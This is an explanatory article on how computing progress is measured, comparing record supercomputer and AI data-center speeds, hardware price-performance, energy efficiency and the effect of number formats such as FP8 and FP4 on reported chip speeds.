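# Record Speed, Cost and Energy Use as Measures of Computing Progress

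## Three measures of computing progress and their units

Computing progress is the growth over time in how much arithmetic computers can do. Three common measures are the speed of the largest single machine or site (record performance), the speed that a dollar of hardware buys (price-performance), and the number of operations a computer completes per joule of electrical energy (energy efficiency). They grow at quite different rates, though they often describe the same chips. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, finds that the computing capacity of the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3× a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts the growth in AI chips' performance per dollar at 1.49× a year, and Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the growth in energy efficiency at roughly 1.4× a year. Over five years, those rates compound to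 factors of about 380, 7 and 5, so a forecast of AI computing depends heavily on which rate the forecaster extrapolates.

### Operations, speeds and number formats

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication of numbers with a fractional part. Computers store floating-point numbers in a form similar to scientific notation, with significant digits and an exponent that sets the position of the point. FLOP measures an amount of work, while FLOP/s measures speed as the number of these operations per second. Large speeds take the prefixes giga (10⁹), tera (10¹²), peta (10¹⁵) and exa (10¹⁸).

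Dividing an amount of computation by a speed gives the time the computation takes. Ostrovsky (2026) estimates in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that training a recent leading language model takes around 10²⁶ FLOP; if everyone on Earth did one operation a second, that would take about 400 million years. A machine running at 2.2 exaflop/s, the current supercomputer record, would need about 17 months.

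That last figure is a little unfair to AI hardware, because the supercomputer record refers to 64-bit numbers and AI training mostly uses shorter ones. A number format sets how many bits store each number. FP64 uses 64 bits and keeps about 16 significant decimal digits, while FP16 uses 16 bits and keeps about three. FP32, FP8 and FP4 are named the same way. Shorter numbers need less circuitry and memory, so a chip can process more of them at once. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* gives the rule of thumb that halving the number of bits roughly doubles a chip's speed, and the common formats for AI have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4. Interpreting a FLOP/s figure therefore requires knowing the number format.

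### Record performance, HPL and the TOP500

Record performance is the speed of the largest single machine or site in operation on a given date. For supercomputers, the standard record is the TOP500, a list of the 500 fastest machines whose owners submit a result on the High Performance Linpack (HPL) benchmark. The list has appeared twice a year since 1993.

HPL measures how long a machine takes to solve a dense system of n linear equations in n unknowns, meaning one in which nearly every unknown appears in every equation. TOP500's *The Linpack Benchmark* prescribes LU factorization with partial pivoting, an organized form of the elimination taught in school that reorders the equations as it goes to limit rounding errors. Prescribing the method fixes the operation count at (2/3)n³ plus much smaller terms. The score is that count divided by the time the machine took.

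TOP500's *Frequently Asked Questions* advises choosing n so that the coefficients fill about 80% of memory. For a small cluster with 1 gigabyte of memory, n is then about 10,000, and the solution takes about 6.7 × 10¹¹ operations. If the cluster finishes in 100 seconds, it scores 6.7 gigaflop/s.

Since the operation count is fixed, a method that solves the problem with fewer operations would inflate the score. The rules therefore bar Strassen's method, which multiplies matrices with fewer multiplications than the standard method. They also bar emulating floating-point arithmetic with integers and solving the system in lower precision before refining the answer.

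A machine's Rmax is the best speed it reaches on HPL, and TOP500 ranks machines by it. Rpeak, the theoretical peak, is calculated without running a program, by multiplying operations per clock cycle, cycles per second and the number of processors. The FAQ's example is an Intel Itanium 2 chip, which completes 4 operations per cycle at 1.5 billion cycles a second and so has a peak of 6 gigaflop/s. The FAQ likens Rpeak to a "speed of light" for the machine, a rate that no program will exceed.

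Rmax falls short of Rpeak by very different amounts on different machines. The table below shows the five fastest machines in June 2026, as listed by TOP500 (2026). The last column is Rmax divided by power.

| System | Rmax (petaflop/s) | Rpeak (petaflop/s) | Rmax ÷ Rpeak | Power (MW) | Gigaflop per joule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine (China) | 2,198 | 2,736 | 80% | 42.2 | 52 |
| El Capitan (US) | 1,809 | 2,821 | 64% | 29.7 | 61 |
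| Frontier (US) | 1,353 | 2,056 | 66% | 24.6 | 55 |
| Aurora (US) | 1,012 | 1,980 | 51% | 38.7 | 26 |
| JUPITER Booster (Germany) | 1,000 | 1,226 | 82% | 15.8 | 63 |

On Rpeak, El Capitan would still hold the record. LineShine leads because it turns more of its theoretical speed into finished work on this particular problem. (The ratios are approximate, since TOP500 calculates Rpeak from the advertised clock rate and some chips run faster than that for short periods.)

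Even Rmax is higher than the speed most applications reach. HPL's calculations are very regular and keep the arithmetic units busy, and TOP500 says no other realistic application gets closer to a system's peak. On HPCG, a companion benchmark that depends much more on moving data through memory, LineShine reaches 22 petaflop/s, 1% of its HPL score.

The record for AI data centers comes from Epoch AI, which estimates how many chips of each type a site holds and converts the counts to H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing power. By this measure, the largest known site in November 2026 was Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, at 1.5 million H100-equivalents. The estimate is more like Rpeak than Rmax because it is based on chip counts rather than a timed run.

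### Price-performance

Price-performance is FLOP/s per dollar of hardware price. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second in FP16. Epoch AI uses a 2025 price of $26,000 for it, which gives about 38 gigaFLOP/s per dollar.

Price is hard to measure because most AI chips have no list price. For Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips, Epoch AI estimates what buyers paid, which includes the designer's profit margin. Google and Amazon designed their chips mainly for their own data centers, so Epoch AI uses what the two companies pay their manufacturing partners. Epoch AI acknowledges that this makes the Google and Amazon chips look less expensive by comparison. The prices cover only the chip or its module, not the rest of the server. The growth rate is 1.49× in constant 2025 dollars and 1.45× without adjusting for inflation.

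Epoch AI also multiplies each chip's peak speed by the number of bits in the number format and reports "bit-operations" per second per dollar. A chip that doubles its speed only by halving the length of its numbers shows no improvement on this measure, while studies that count plain FLOP/s would record a doubling.

Converting FLOP/s per dollar into FLOP per dollar, the total computation a dollar buys, requires knowing how long a chip lasts and how busy it is, because a buyer pays for the chip once and then runs it for years. The H100's 38 gigaflop/s per dollar would become about 5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar if the chip ran continuously at peak for four years. Rental prices don't need this conversion, since a customer who pays by the hour is already buying an amount of computation.

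### Energy efficiency and the Green500

Energy efficiency is FLOP/s per watt. A watt is one joule per second, so the seconds cancel:

(FLOP/s) ÷ (joule/s) = FLOP per joule

FLOP/s per watt thus equals FLOP per joule, and calculating it requires no assumption about the machine's lifetime. LineShine performs 2.198 × 10¹⁸ operations and uses 42.2 million joules every second, or 52 gigaflop per joule.

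The Green500 ranks the machines of the TOP500 by this figure instead of by speed, which changes the order almost completely. According to TOP500 (2026), KAIROS, a system at the University of Toulouse, ranked first in June 2026 with 73.3 gigaflop per joule. It ranked 446th on the TOP500, and LineShine is about 720 times as fast. Small systems have a slight advantage on the Green500 because efficiency tends to fall as otherwise identical machines get bigger.

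Efficiency figures from different sources can differ widely for similar hardware. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) reports up to 1,400 gigaflop per joule for the H100, 19 times the KAIROS figure, although KAIROS runs on chips of the same Nvidia generation. Most of that gap comes from the number format, which is FP16 for the H100 figure and FP64 for KAIROS. The rest comes from comparing one chip's specification sheet with a measured run on a whole system. Efficiency figures also depend on where the power is measured. Ostrovsky notes that less than half of the power an AI data center consumes goes to the chips, so the whole site's efficiency is less than half that of the chips alone.

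### Growth factors and doubling times

Some series report growth per year and others report doubling times. If a quantity grows by a factor g each year, it grows by gᵀ in T years. Setting gᵀ = 2 and solving gives the doubling time:

T = ln 2 / ln g

| Growth factor per year (g) | Doubling time (T) | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.37× | 2.2 years | 23× |
| 1.49× | 1.7 years | 54× |
| 2.5× | 9 months | 9,500× |

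In the other direction, g = 2^(1/T) with T in years, which is how a doubling every seven months becomes 3.3× a year.

The formula is useful for checking published numbers. Growth of 40% a year means doubling every 2.1 years, which agrees with the two years given in Epoch AI's 2024 article on energy efficiency. *What you need to know about AI chips* pairs the same 40% with a doubling time of 2.7 years, but that doubling time means growth of 29% a year. Of the two figures, the 40% has more support elsewhere in Epoch AI's work.

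A single growth factor also hides changes within the period. Performance per dollar of the chips sold grew only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled annually as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The 49% annual growth rate comes from a line fitted through both stretches. Its 90% confidence interval is 36% to 66%, equivalent to doubling every 1.4 to 2.3 years.

### Best, average and total

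Each measure can describe the best hardware available on a given date, the average hardware sold, or all the hardware installed. People often compare data series of different kinds as if they were the same kind, which can cause large errors.

Growth on the TOP500 list depends on which machines are measured. TOP500 (2026) reports that the ten leading systems did not change between June and November 2026, so the top speed did not grow. TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) puts the combined speed of all 500 systems at 18.73 exaflop/s in June, and OpenNET's Russian-language report *Опубликована 68 редакция рейтинга самых высокопроизводительных суперкомпьютеров* (2026) puts it at 19.57 exaflop/s in November, an increase of 4.5%. The speed of the slowest listed machine rose 7%, from 2.66 to 2.85 petaflop/s. The average listed machine runs at about 39 petaflop/s, one fifty-sixth of LineShine's speed.

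With chips, the average trails the best because a better chip changes the average only once people buy it in quantity. Epoch AI's average is total performance sold divided by total spending:

performance per dollar = Σ(performance × units sold) ÷ Σ(price × units sold)

Google's TPU v6e entered this series in the third quarter of 2024 with 5.7 times the performance per dollar of an H100 at its 2025 price. It accounted for about half a percent of that quarter's spending, so it barely affected the average. At the end of 2025, the average dollar bought 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations per second, while a dollar spent on the TPU v6e bought 3.6 × 10¹². Part of that gap comes from pricing Google's chips at procurement cost.

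The rates of 1.49× per dollar and 1.4× per joule suggest that price-performance is improving faster than energy efficiency, but the first describes the average chip sold and the second describes leading chips. Epoch AI has estimated that the cost-effectiveness of leading chips improves by 30% a year, which is slower than the 40% for energy efficiency. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) also finds faster gains per watt than per dollar. It separates the top Nvidia chip of each year from the full data center range, and finds that prices and power draw grew almost twice as fast for the top chips as for the full range. The estimates also cover different periods (Epoch AI's 49% starts only in 2023), so the difference between average and leading chips may not explain all of the disagreement.

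Total computing power can be measured as a stock, meaning all existing chips, or as a flow, meaning the new chips sold in a given period. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, from January 2026, reports that the global stock passed 15 million H100-equivalents. The 2.5× a year in Epoch AI's *AI chips* is the growth in a flow, the computing power sold each quarter. The stock would settle at the same growth rate only if sales kept growing at that pace for some years. Some of the chips sold are also not yet running.

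The largest single site in January 2026 had about 470,000 H100-equivalents, or about 3% of the world's stock of AI chips. The record size for a single site doubles every seven months, while new chip sales double every nine. If both trends hold, the largest site will have a growing share of the world's AI chips. That share can grow for a long time from 3%, but not indefinitely.

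## How total performance splits into efficiency and scale

A machine's speed equals the speed each dollar buys multiplied by the number of dollars spent. It also equals the speed each watt supports multiplied by the number of watts:

performance = (performance ÷ dollars) × dollars = (performance ÷ watts) × watts

This identity is true by definition, since the dollars and the watts cancel. It is useful because it separates two ways of getting a faster machine, using more efficient hardware and using more hardware.

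Colossus, a site in Memphis built by the AI company xAI, illustrates the split. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) estimates that in March 2025 it had 200,000 Nvidia chips, $7 billion of hardware and a power requirement of 300 MW. Its peak FP16 speed was 1.98 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Dividing that speed by the hardware cost gives 28 gigaflop/s per dollar, and dividing it by the power requirement gives 660 gigaflop per joule. Multiplying either efficiency by the corresponding total, cost or power, gives the speed again.

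Both figures are lower than those of a single H100, because the cost of Colossus includes servers and networking as well as chips, and its power includes cooling. The identity holds only if the ratio and the total are based on the same dollars or the same watts. Multiplying the price-performance of a bare chip by the budget for a whole data center would overstate the site's speed.

### Growth rates and dollars per watt

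If performance per dollar grows by a factor a each year and spending grows by a factor b, performance grows by a × b. The logarithms add:

ln(growth in performance) = ln(growth in performance per dollar) + ln(growth in dollars)

The same holds for watts. Because logarithms add, each factor's share of the total growth is the logarithm of its own growth divided by the logarithm of performance growth. A quicker way to get the share is to divide performance's doubling time by the factor's. If performance doubles every 7 months and power every 10, power accounts for 7/10 of the growth.

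Dividing energy efficiency by price-performance leaves dollars per watt:

(performance ÷ watts) ÷ (performance ÷ dollars) = dollars ÷ watts

For a given set of machines, performance per watt and performance per dollar can grow at different rates only if the amount spent per watt changes. Suppose a new chip is twice as fast as the old one, uses the same power and costs 1.5 times as much. Performance per watt doubles, but performance per dollar rises only 1.33×, because buyers pay 1.5 times as much for each watt of hardware.

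This reasoning requires both measures to cover the same machines, years and number format.

### Leading AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025

Pilz and colleagues compiled a dataset of about 500 AI supercomputers that began operating between 2019 and early 2025. To qualify, a system had to occupy a single campus, use chips suited to AI training and reach at least 1% of the speed of the leading system at the time. The researchers ran automated web searches, used a language model to extract the names of possible systems and checked them by hand. They also drew on company announcements and TOP500 entries. They estimate that the dataset covers 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity.

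The growth rates come from regressions on the 57 systems that were among the world's ten fastest in FP16 when they first became operational. Speed here is the sum of the advertised peak speeds of all the chips in a system, so it resembles Rpeak. Costs are in 2025 dollars.

| Quantity | Growth per year | 90% confidence interval | Share of performance growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | 2.54× | 2.35–2.74 | 100% |
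| Number of chips | 1.60× | 1.45–1.78 | 50% |
| Performance per chip | 1.60× | 1.49–1.71 | 50% |
| Hardware cost | 1.92× | 1.76–2.11 | 70% |
| Performance per dollar | 1.36× | 1.29–1.42 | 33% |
| Power | 1.95× | 1.77–2.15 | 72% |
| Performance per watt | 1.34× | 1.25–1.43 | 31% |

Most of the growth in total performance came from spending more money and using more power. Growth of 2.54× a year compounds to a factor of 106 over five years. Higher spending contributed a factor of 26, and better price-performance contributed the remaining factor of 4. When the same growth is split by power, extra watts contributed a factor of 28 and better energy efficiency a little under 4.

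The paper's headline figures, which are rounded to fewer digits, do not satisfy the identity exactly. Dividing performance growth of 2.5× by cost growth of 1.9× gives 1.32× per dollar, and dividing it by power growth of 2.0× gives 1.25× per watt. The direct fits are 1.36× and 1.34×, respectively. Rounding explains more than half of the gap for power, since 2.54 ÷ 1.95 is 1.30.

The rest of the difference comes from fitting each trend separately. If the least-squares fits to the logarithms all used the same systems, they would satisfy the identity exactly, so they probably cover slightly different sets. For example, the paper gives a speed but no cost or power figure for Sunway OceanLight, a Chinese machine that led the field in 2021. The remaining differences are small, since 1.32 and 1.30 both lie within the confidence intervals of the direct fits.

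The split by chips looks more even than the split by dollars or watts, with half the growth coming from more chips and half from faster ones. But dividing the growth in total cost and power by the growth in the number of chips shows that cost and power use per chip each rose about 1.2× a year. Some of the improvement in performance per chip therefore came from spending more money and using more power on each chip, so the split by chips understates the importance of scale.

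Company-owned systems show the role of spending more clearly. The leading company systems' speed grew 2.69× a year, compared with 1.9× for the leading government and university systems. Company systems' performance per dollar grew 1.33× a year and their performance per watt grew 1.27×, both slightly less than in the full group of leading systems. Their speed grew faster than the full group's because their hardware spending grew 2.06× a year and their power use grew 2.16×.

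The split also depends on the number format. Using each system's highest speed in any format from 32 bits down to 8, instead of its FP16 speed, leaves performance growth almost unchanged at 2.55× a year, but performance per dollar and per watt both grow 1.51× a year. Hardware cost grows 1.76× a year, which differs from the FP16 trend because the list of top-ten systems also changes. Spending's share of performance growth falls from 70% to 60%.

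The record itself grew 1.9× a year between January 2019 and March 2025. Summit, a US government machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, held it at the start of that period with 3.46 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s in FP16, and Colossus was 57 times as fast at the end. The regression gives a higher rate because it covers all the systems entering the top ten, and the largest machines from before 2019 were well above its trend line.

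### How the costs and power were estimated

Few owners publish what their machines cost or how much power they need. Where they don't, Pilz and colleagues use two formulas:

cost = chip price × number of chips × 1.64 × 1.23 × 0.85

power = rated chip power × number of chips × 2.03 × PUE

In the cost formula, the factor of 1.64 covers the rest of the server, 1.23 covers the networking between servers, and 0.85 applies a 15% discount for large buyers. In the power formula, 2.03 covers other computing equipment, such as processors and network switches. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the power entering the data center divided by the power reaching the computing equipment. The paper's estimate of PUE for AI data centers falls from 1.22 in 2019 to 1.10 in 2025. For Colossus, 200,000 chips at 700 watts each need 140 MW, and multiplying by 2.03 and 1.10 gives a total of about 313 MW.

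The number of chips is a factor in performance, cost and power, so it cancels out of both efficiency ratios. For an estimated system, performance per dollar and per watt depend only on the chip's specifications and price, multiplied by factors that are constant or change slowly. The fitted efficiency gains therefore come mostly from the chips. They can't show whether the rest of the server became more or less efficient, because the estimates use a fixed share for its power.

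The method probably gets the growth in scale roughly right, even if the level for any one machine is wrong. Owners reported power for 15% of the systems, and those values have a correlation of 0.97 with the estimates. The cost estimates are weaker; the researchers expect them to be within a factor of three of the truth 90% of the time. A constant error, such as a discount that is always too small, would not change the growth rate, but discounts that grew or shrank over the period would.

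### Has spending per watt changed?

In the 2019–2025 regressions, cost and power grew at almost the same rate, so dollars per watt stayed about flat. This is why price-performance and energy efficiency changed at nearly the same rate. However, the confidence intervals are wide enough that dollars per watt could have changed by several percent a year.

Of the two record holders, Summit cost about $15 per watt and the later Colossus about $23, which suggests that spending per watt rose. But Summit is a poor baseline because its buyer reportedly got nearly half off the price of the chips. If the discount on Colossus was smaller, spending per watt would appear to rise even if list prices had not changed.

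Chip data also suggest that dollars per watt rose. Epoch AI estimates that the performance of leading chips grew 30% a year per dollar and 40% per watt, which implies a rise of about 8% a year. Del Sozzo and colleagues found faster gains per watt for Nvidia's data center chips, which also imply a rise.

In NVIDIA's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), chief executive Jensen Huang put the company's part of a one-gigawatt data center at $20–25 billion for the Hopper generation of chips, which includes the H100, and at about $30 billion for its successor, Blackwell. He expected the figure to be higher still for Rubin, the generation after that. The increase from Hopper to Blackwell is 20–50%, or 10–22% a year with about two years between the generations.

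Those figures cover only what Nvidia sells, so some of the increase could come from Nvidia supplying equipment that data centers used to buy from others. In that case, the total cost of a site would rise more slowly than those figures. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates a typical total of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, of which $30 billion is IT hardware. For Rubin, Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* reports up to 3,557 server racks at about $9.1 million each, or roughly $32 billion for the racks. The two estimates may define the gigawatt differently, so they are weak evidence of a trend.

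Spending per watt has probably risen with recent Nvidia generations, after changing little on average in the earlier data. If so, energy efficiency should have improved faster than price-performance on the same machines.

### Computing and power at the largest sites since 2024

The same division works for the largest AI data centers, whose computing capacity has grown 3.3× a year since August 2024. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for IT power at a single site has grown 2.3× a year since mid-2024, doubling every ten months. Dividing capacity growth by power growth shows that performance per watt has grown about 1.4× a year. Power accounts for about 70% of the growth in capacity, about the same share as in the 2019–2025 data, although both are now growing faster.

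This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. For most sites, Epoch AI estimates computing capacity by multiplying the site's power by the energy efficiency of the chips it probably uses, so dividing capacity by power largely returns the assumed efficiency. For a few sites, including Colossus 2, the chips have been disclosed.

The trend in capacity is also uncertain, because it rests on only ten record-setting observations. When Epoch AI randomly varied the capacities and opening dates in 1,000 simulations, the middle 90% of growth rates ranged from 2.3× to 5.1× a year. If capacity grew at the low end of that range and power also grew 2.3× a year, energy efficiency would not have improved. That combination is unlikely, because an error in a site's estimated power usually carries over into its estimated capacity.

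The records for computing capacity and power can also belong to different sites. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle first in November 2026, at about 1,037 MW of IT power, ahead of Colossus 2 at about 946 MW. But Colossus 2 has the most computing capacity, because its chips do more computation per watt. The ratio of the two records is therefore not the efficiency of any data center, although the ratio's growth over several years can still approximate the trend in efficiency.

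### What the identity leaves open

How much people spend on hardware depends on what the hardware can do, so the finding that spending accounts for 70% of the growth doesn't mean that performance would have grown almost as fast without better chips. Suppose performance per dollar doubles, and buyers respond by tripling the computing power they buy because many more uses are now worth paying for. Their spending rises by 50%. The identity attributes 63% of the growth (ln 2 ÷ ln 3) to price-performance and 37% to spending, even though the better chip caused all of it.

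Pilz and colleagues describe a cycle in which investment paid for larger and better machines, companies used them to build more capable AI, and that AI attracted users and more investment. They consider the surge in investment the main driver of the growth, but their regressions measure how fast each factor grew and can't test what caused that growth.

Energy efficiency can raise spending too. Huang argued on the same call that a customer with one gigawatt of power can earn more only by getting more work out of each watt, so revenue depends directly on performance per watt. Nvidia benefits if customers believe this, but the argument is sound for a site that can sell all its computing and can't get more power. Such a customer would also pay more for a more efficient chip, which raises dollars per watt and slows the improvement in price-performance.

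A forecaster who changes one factor and leaves the other alone is making an assumption about how buyers behave, because the identity doesn't determine how one factor responds to the other. If chips stopped improving, companies might spend more to keep their computing power growing at the same rate. They might also spend less, because new hardware would offer little advantage over what they already owned.

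## What counts as an operation: number formats and peak speeds

Nvidia's top data center chip of 2025, the B300, is 2.3 to 7.1 times as fast as the H100, depending on how an analyst treats number formats. In 64-bit arithmetic, it is slower.

### Shorter numbers, tensor cores and sparsity

Wiring that carries one 32-bit number to a chip's arithmetic units each clock cycle can carry two 16-bit numbers instead. The chip then needs two multipliers in place of one, but they fit easily because each needs only about a quarter of the circuitry. Long multiplication takes one small product for each pair of digits, so halving the number of digits in both numbers quarters the number of products. Data flow, more than multiplier size, usually limits the gain in speed to a factor of two.

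Chip designers do not always keep to that factor. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that going from 32 bits to 64 typically cuts a GPU's speed by a factor of 16 or more, because AI rarely needs 64-bit arithmetic and Nvidia devotes little chip space to it. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the type of chip that does most AI computing.) Among the shorter formats, the B300 performs 14,000 teraflop/s in FP4 and 4,500 in FP8, a ratio of 3.1.

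An ordinary arithmetic unit on an Nvidia GPU does one multiply-add per clock cycle. It multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total, which counts as two operations. In 2017 Nvidia added tensor cores, which work on small matrices. A first-generation tensor core multiplied two 4×4 matrices of FP16 numbers and added a third matrix to the result. Each of the 16 entries in the result took four multiply-adds, so the tensor core did 64 multiply-adds, or 128 operations, per cycle. It also used each fetched number four times, which reduced the amount of data it had to fetch. Later generations handle larger matrices and more formats. Tensor cores are useful only for matrix arithmetic, which makes up most of the computation in AI models.

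Since 2020, tensor cores have also been able to skip zeros that follow a fixed pattern. In this pattern, called 2:4 sparsity, at least two of every four consecutive numbers must be zero. The chip skips those two multiplications and finishes in half the time. The peak speed on the specification sheet includes the skipped operations, so it is twice as high as it would be without sparsity. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, Nvidia normally reports speeds with sparsity, although the doubled figure doesn't apply to most uses. The H100's advertised FP8 speed of 3,958 teraflop/s is therefore 1,979 teraflop/s for ordinary, or "dense", data.

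### Growth rates by format

Del Sozzo and colleagues fitted exponential trends to the specifications of 102 Nvidia data center GPUs, from the generation introduced in 2006 to the B300. The speeds below are peaks without sparsity, with tensor cores used on chips that have them.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| FP16 speed | 62% | 1.43 years |
| FP32 speed | 51% | 1.67 years |
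| FP64 speed, chips with many FP64 units | 40% | 2.05 years |
| FP64 speed, chips with few FP64 units | 20% | 3.79 years |
| Memory bandwidth | 23% | 3.41 years |

Counting sparsity raises the FP16 growth rate from 62% to 73% a year. Sparsity is a one-time doubling of peak speed, but only chips from 2020 onward have it, so counting it lifts the later end of the trend line and makes growth look faster over the whole period.

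Tensor cores affect the fit in the same way. Together with the FP16 hardware that Nvidia introduced in 2016, they raised FP16 speed roughly tenfold within a couple of years. For chips from before 2016, the study reasonably uses FP32 speed in the FP16 series, because those chips could process 16-bit numbers only on 32-bit hardware. The FP32 series also switches formats. From 2020 it uses TF32, a tensor core format that keeps only about as many significant digits as FP16. So even the single-format trends include some gains from shorter numbers.

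Earlier work by Epoch AI found much slower growth, 36% a year in FP16 and 28% in FP32. It covered 170 devices from several makers and put tensor core speeds in a separate series from ordinary speeds. Del Sozzo and colleagues prefer to combine them because the two types of unit compete for the same area on a chip. Their combined series better shows how much faster Nvidia's chips became at matrix arithmetic. But anyone who uses it to forecast growth of 62% a year has to assume another advance as valuable as the tensor core, and Del Sozzo and colleagues themselves doubt that the trend will continue at that rate.

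The FP64 rates also need caution because the FP64 speed of Nvidia's best chips peaked with the H100 in 2022 and has fallen since. The 2.05-year doubling time leaves out the B300's drop in speed, because that chip has too few FP64 units to belong in the faster-growing FP64 group. The technology doesn't force this decline, since AMD's leading chip of 2025 is 63 times as fast as the B300 in FP64. Nvidia appears to have given the chip space to shorter formats, which its AI customers use.

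### Huang's law

Nvidia has publicized a much higher rate of progress. "Huang's law", named after Nvidia's chief executive, is based on the peak speeds of successive chip generations, each measured in the shortest format the chip supports. The version shown at the Computex trade fair in 2024 runs from the P100 of 2016, with 19 teraflop/s in FP16, to the B200 of 2024, with 20,000 teraflop/s in FP4 with sparsity. That is a gain of about 1,000× in eight years, or 138% a year.

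Del Sozzo and colleagues object that this mixes formats and uses only five chips or generations. The resulting rate is nearly double 73%, the highest they find for any single format, even with sparsity.

Formats and sparsity explain about two-thirds of the gap between 138% and 62% a year, measured on a logarithmic scale. Going from 16 bits to 4 accounts for a factor of 4, and sparsity for a factor of 2. Dividing out both leaves 132× over eight years, or 84% a year, which is still well above 62%. The rest of the gap comes from the choice of chips and years. The comparison starts just before Nvidia introduced tensor cores and ends with a chip that joins two pieces of silicon, so it captures two large steps in a short period.

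Huang's law has a problem as a forecast because number formats can't keep shrinking. An FP4 number can take only 15 different values, from −6 to 6, and its 4 bits can be halved only twice more before a single bit is left. If each halving doubled peak speed, as usual, the two together would raise it by a factor of 4, even if AI models could tolerate such small formats.

The law is easier to defend as a description of the past. If a model trained with 8-bit numbers is as good as one trained with 16-bit numbers, the developer has got twice as much useful work from the chip. Whether to count that gain depends on how well models train and run in short formats.

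### Training with 8 and 4 bits

Developers have largely accepted 8 bits. Epoch AI believes that most frontier training runs use 8-bit floating-point numbers, without sparsity.

The best evidence for 4-bit training comes from Nvidia's own researchers, in *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025). They trained a language model with 12 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), once in FP8 and once mainly in NVFP4, Nvidia's 4-bit format. In NVFP4, every block of 16 numbers shares an 8-bit scale factor, chosen so that the largest number in the block maps to the top of the FP4 range. This adds half a bit per number, so the format takes about 4.5 bits per number.

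The two models performed almost equally well. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the NVFP4 model scored 62.58% and the FP8 model 62.62%. The NVFP4 model did slightly better in mathematics but worse in coding, where it scored 56.7% against 59.5%. The researchers suspect the coding gap is noise. The NVFP4 model's loss, the prediction error that training tries to reduce, was less than 1% higher than the FP8 model's for most of the run and a little over 1.5% higher at the end.

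Parts of that training used more than 4 bits. Training failed when the researchers put every linear layer (a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix of parameters) in FP4. They kept 16% of these layers in a 16-bit format, along with the attention calculations, which relate the tokens in a text to each other. They also stored the main copy of the parameters in FP32.

This reduces the speed gain. On Nvidia's GB200, FP4 arithmetic runs four times as fast as 16-bit arithmetic. If the 16-bit layers account for 16% of the work, the linear layers need 0.16 + 0.84 ÷ 4 = 0.37 of the time they would take entirely in 16 bits, a speedup of 2.7× instead of 4×. The overall gain would be lower still, because attention doesn't speed up and the method adds some work, such as spreading out unusually large values before rounding. The paper is mainly about accuracy and doesn't try to establish how much time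 the method saves.

The experiment was also small by current standards. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, it took about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, less than 1% of the 10²⁶ that training a recent leading model takes. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026), a later comparison of training methods, covers medium-scale models. It leaves open whether its conclusions hold for larger production runs or for post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant.

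Forecasters have good reason to count the full gain from FP8. For FP4 training at the largest scale, the public evidence supports a smaller gain than the peak speeds suggest. Low precision causes fewer problems when running a finished model, and Epoch AI considers 4-bit integers a more likely format there.

### Two normalized units

Analysts who want one number for chips with different formats mostly use one of two units. US export controls on AI chips use Total Processing Performance (TPP):

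TPP = peak speed in teraflop/s × bits per number

Total processing performance (TPP) multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it processes, as Epoch AI's bit-operations do. Doubling the speed by halving the bit length therefore leaves TPP unchanged. If a chip supports several formats, its TPP is the highest result among them, excluding any speedup from sparsity.

The H100-equivalent instead uses a fixed format. Epoch AI divides a chip's dense 8-bit speed by the H100's, which is 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, and doesn't count FP4 speed.

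The B300 comes out quite differently in the two units:

| Measure | H100 | B300 | B300 ÷ H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak in shortest format (teraflop/s) | 1,979 (FP8) | 14,000 (FP4) | 7.1 |
| TPP | 15,832 | 56,000 | 3.5 |
| H100-equivalents | 1 | 2.3 | 2.3 |

In FP8, the B300's TPP would be 4,500 × 8 = 36,000, or 2.3 times the H100's, the same ratio as in H100-equivalents. In FP4, its TPP rises to 56,000 because its FP4 speed is 3.1 times its FP8 speed instead of double. TPP thus cancels the ordinary gain from shorter numbers but still rises with any extra hardware a designer devotes to them.

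For a company that trains in FP8, the relevant ratio is 2.3. A company that runs models in 4 bits might get closer to 7.1, since the H100 has no FP4 hardware and would have to use a longer format. The TPP ratio of 3.5 doesn't correspond to either job. It suits an export rule because it compares how much arithmetic hardware chips contain, but it is a poor guide to how much faster a particular model will train. If training moves to FP4, H100-equivalents will understate the progress of chips like the B300.

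### Peak speed and delivered speed

All of these figures are peak speeds. A chip's utilization is the share of its peak speed that it reaches on a real job. Utilization is always below 100%, partly because Nvidia calculates peak speeds from a boost clock rate that a chip can sustain only briefly before it overheats or exceeds its power rating.

A more serious limit for many jobs is memory bandwidth, the number of bytes per second that move between a chip and its memory. A simple model gives the best speed a job can reach:

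attainable speed = the smaller of peak speed and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte)

The P100 had a peak of 19 teraflop/s and a bandwidth of 732 gigabytes per second, so it had to do about 26 operations for every byte it loaded to reach its peak. Multiplying a large matrix by a single column of numbers takes only about one operation per byte, because each FP16 entry takes up two bytes and is used in one multiply-add, which counts as two operations. The P100 would therefore run at about 4% of its peak. Multiplying two large matrices allows more operations per byte, because the chip can use each number many times once it has loaded it. For n×n matrices in FP16, the ratio can reach about n/3 operations per byte, which is over 300 when n is 1,000.

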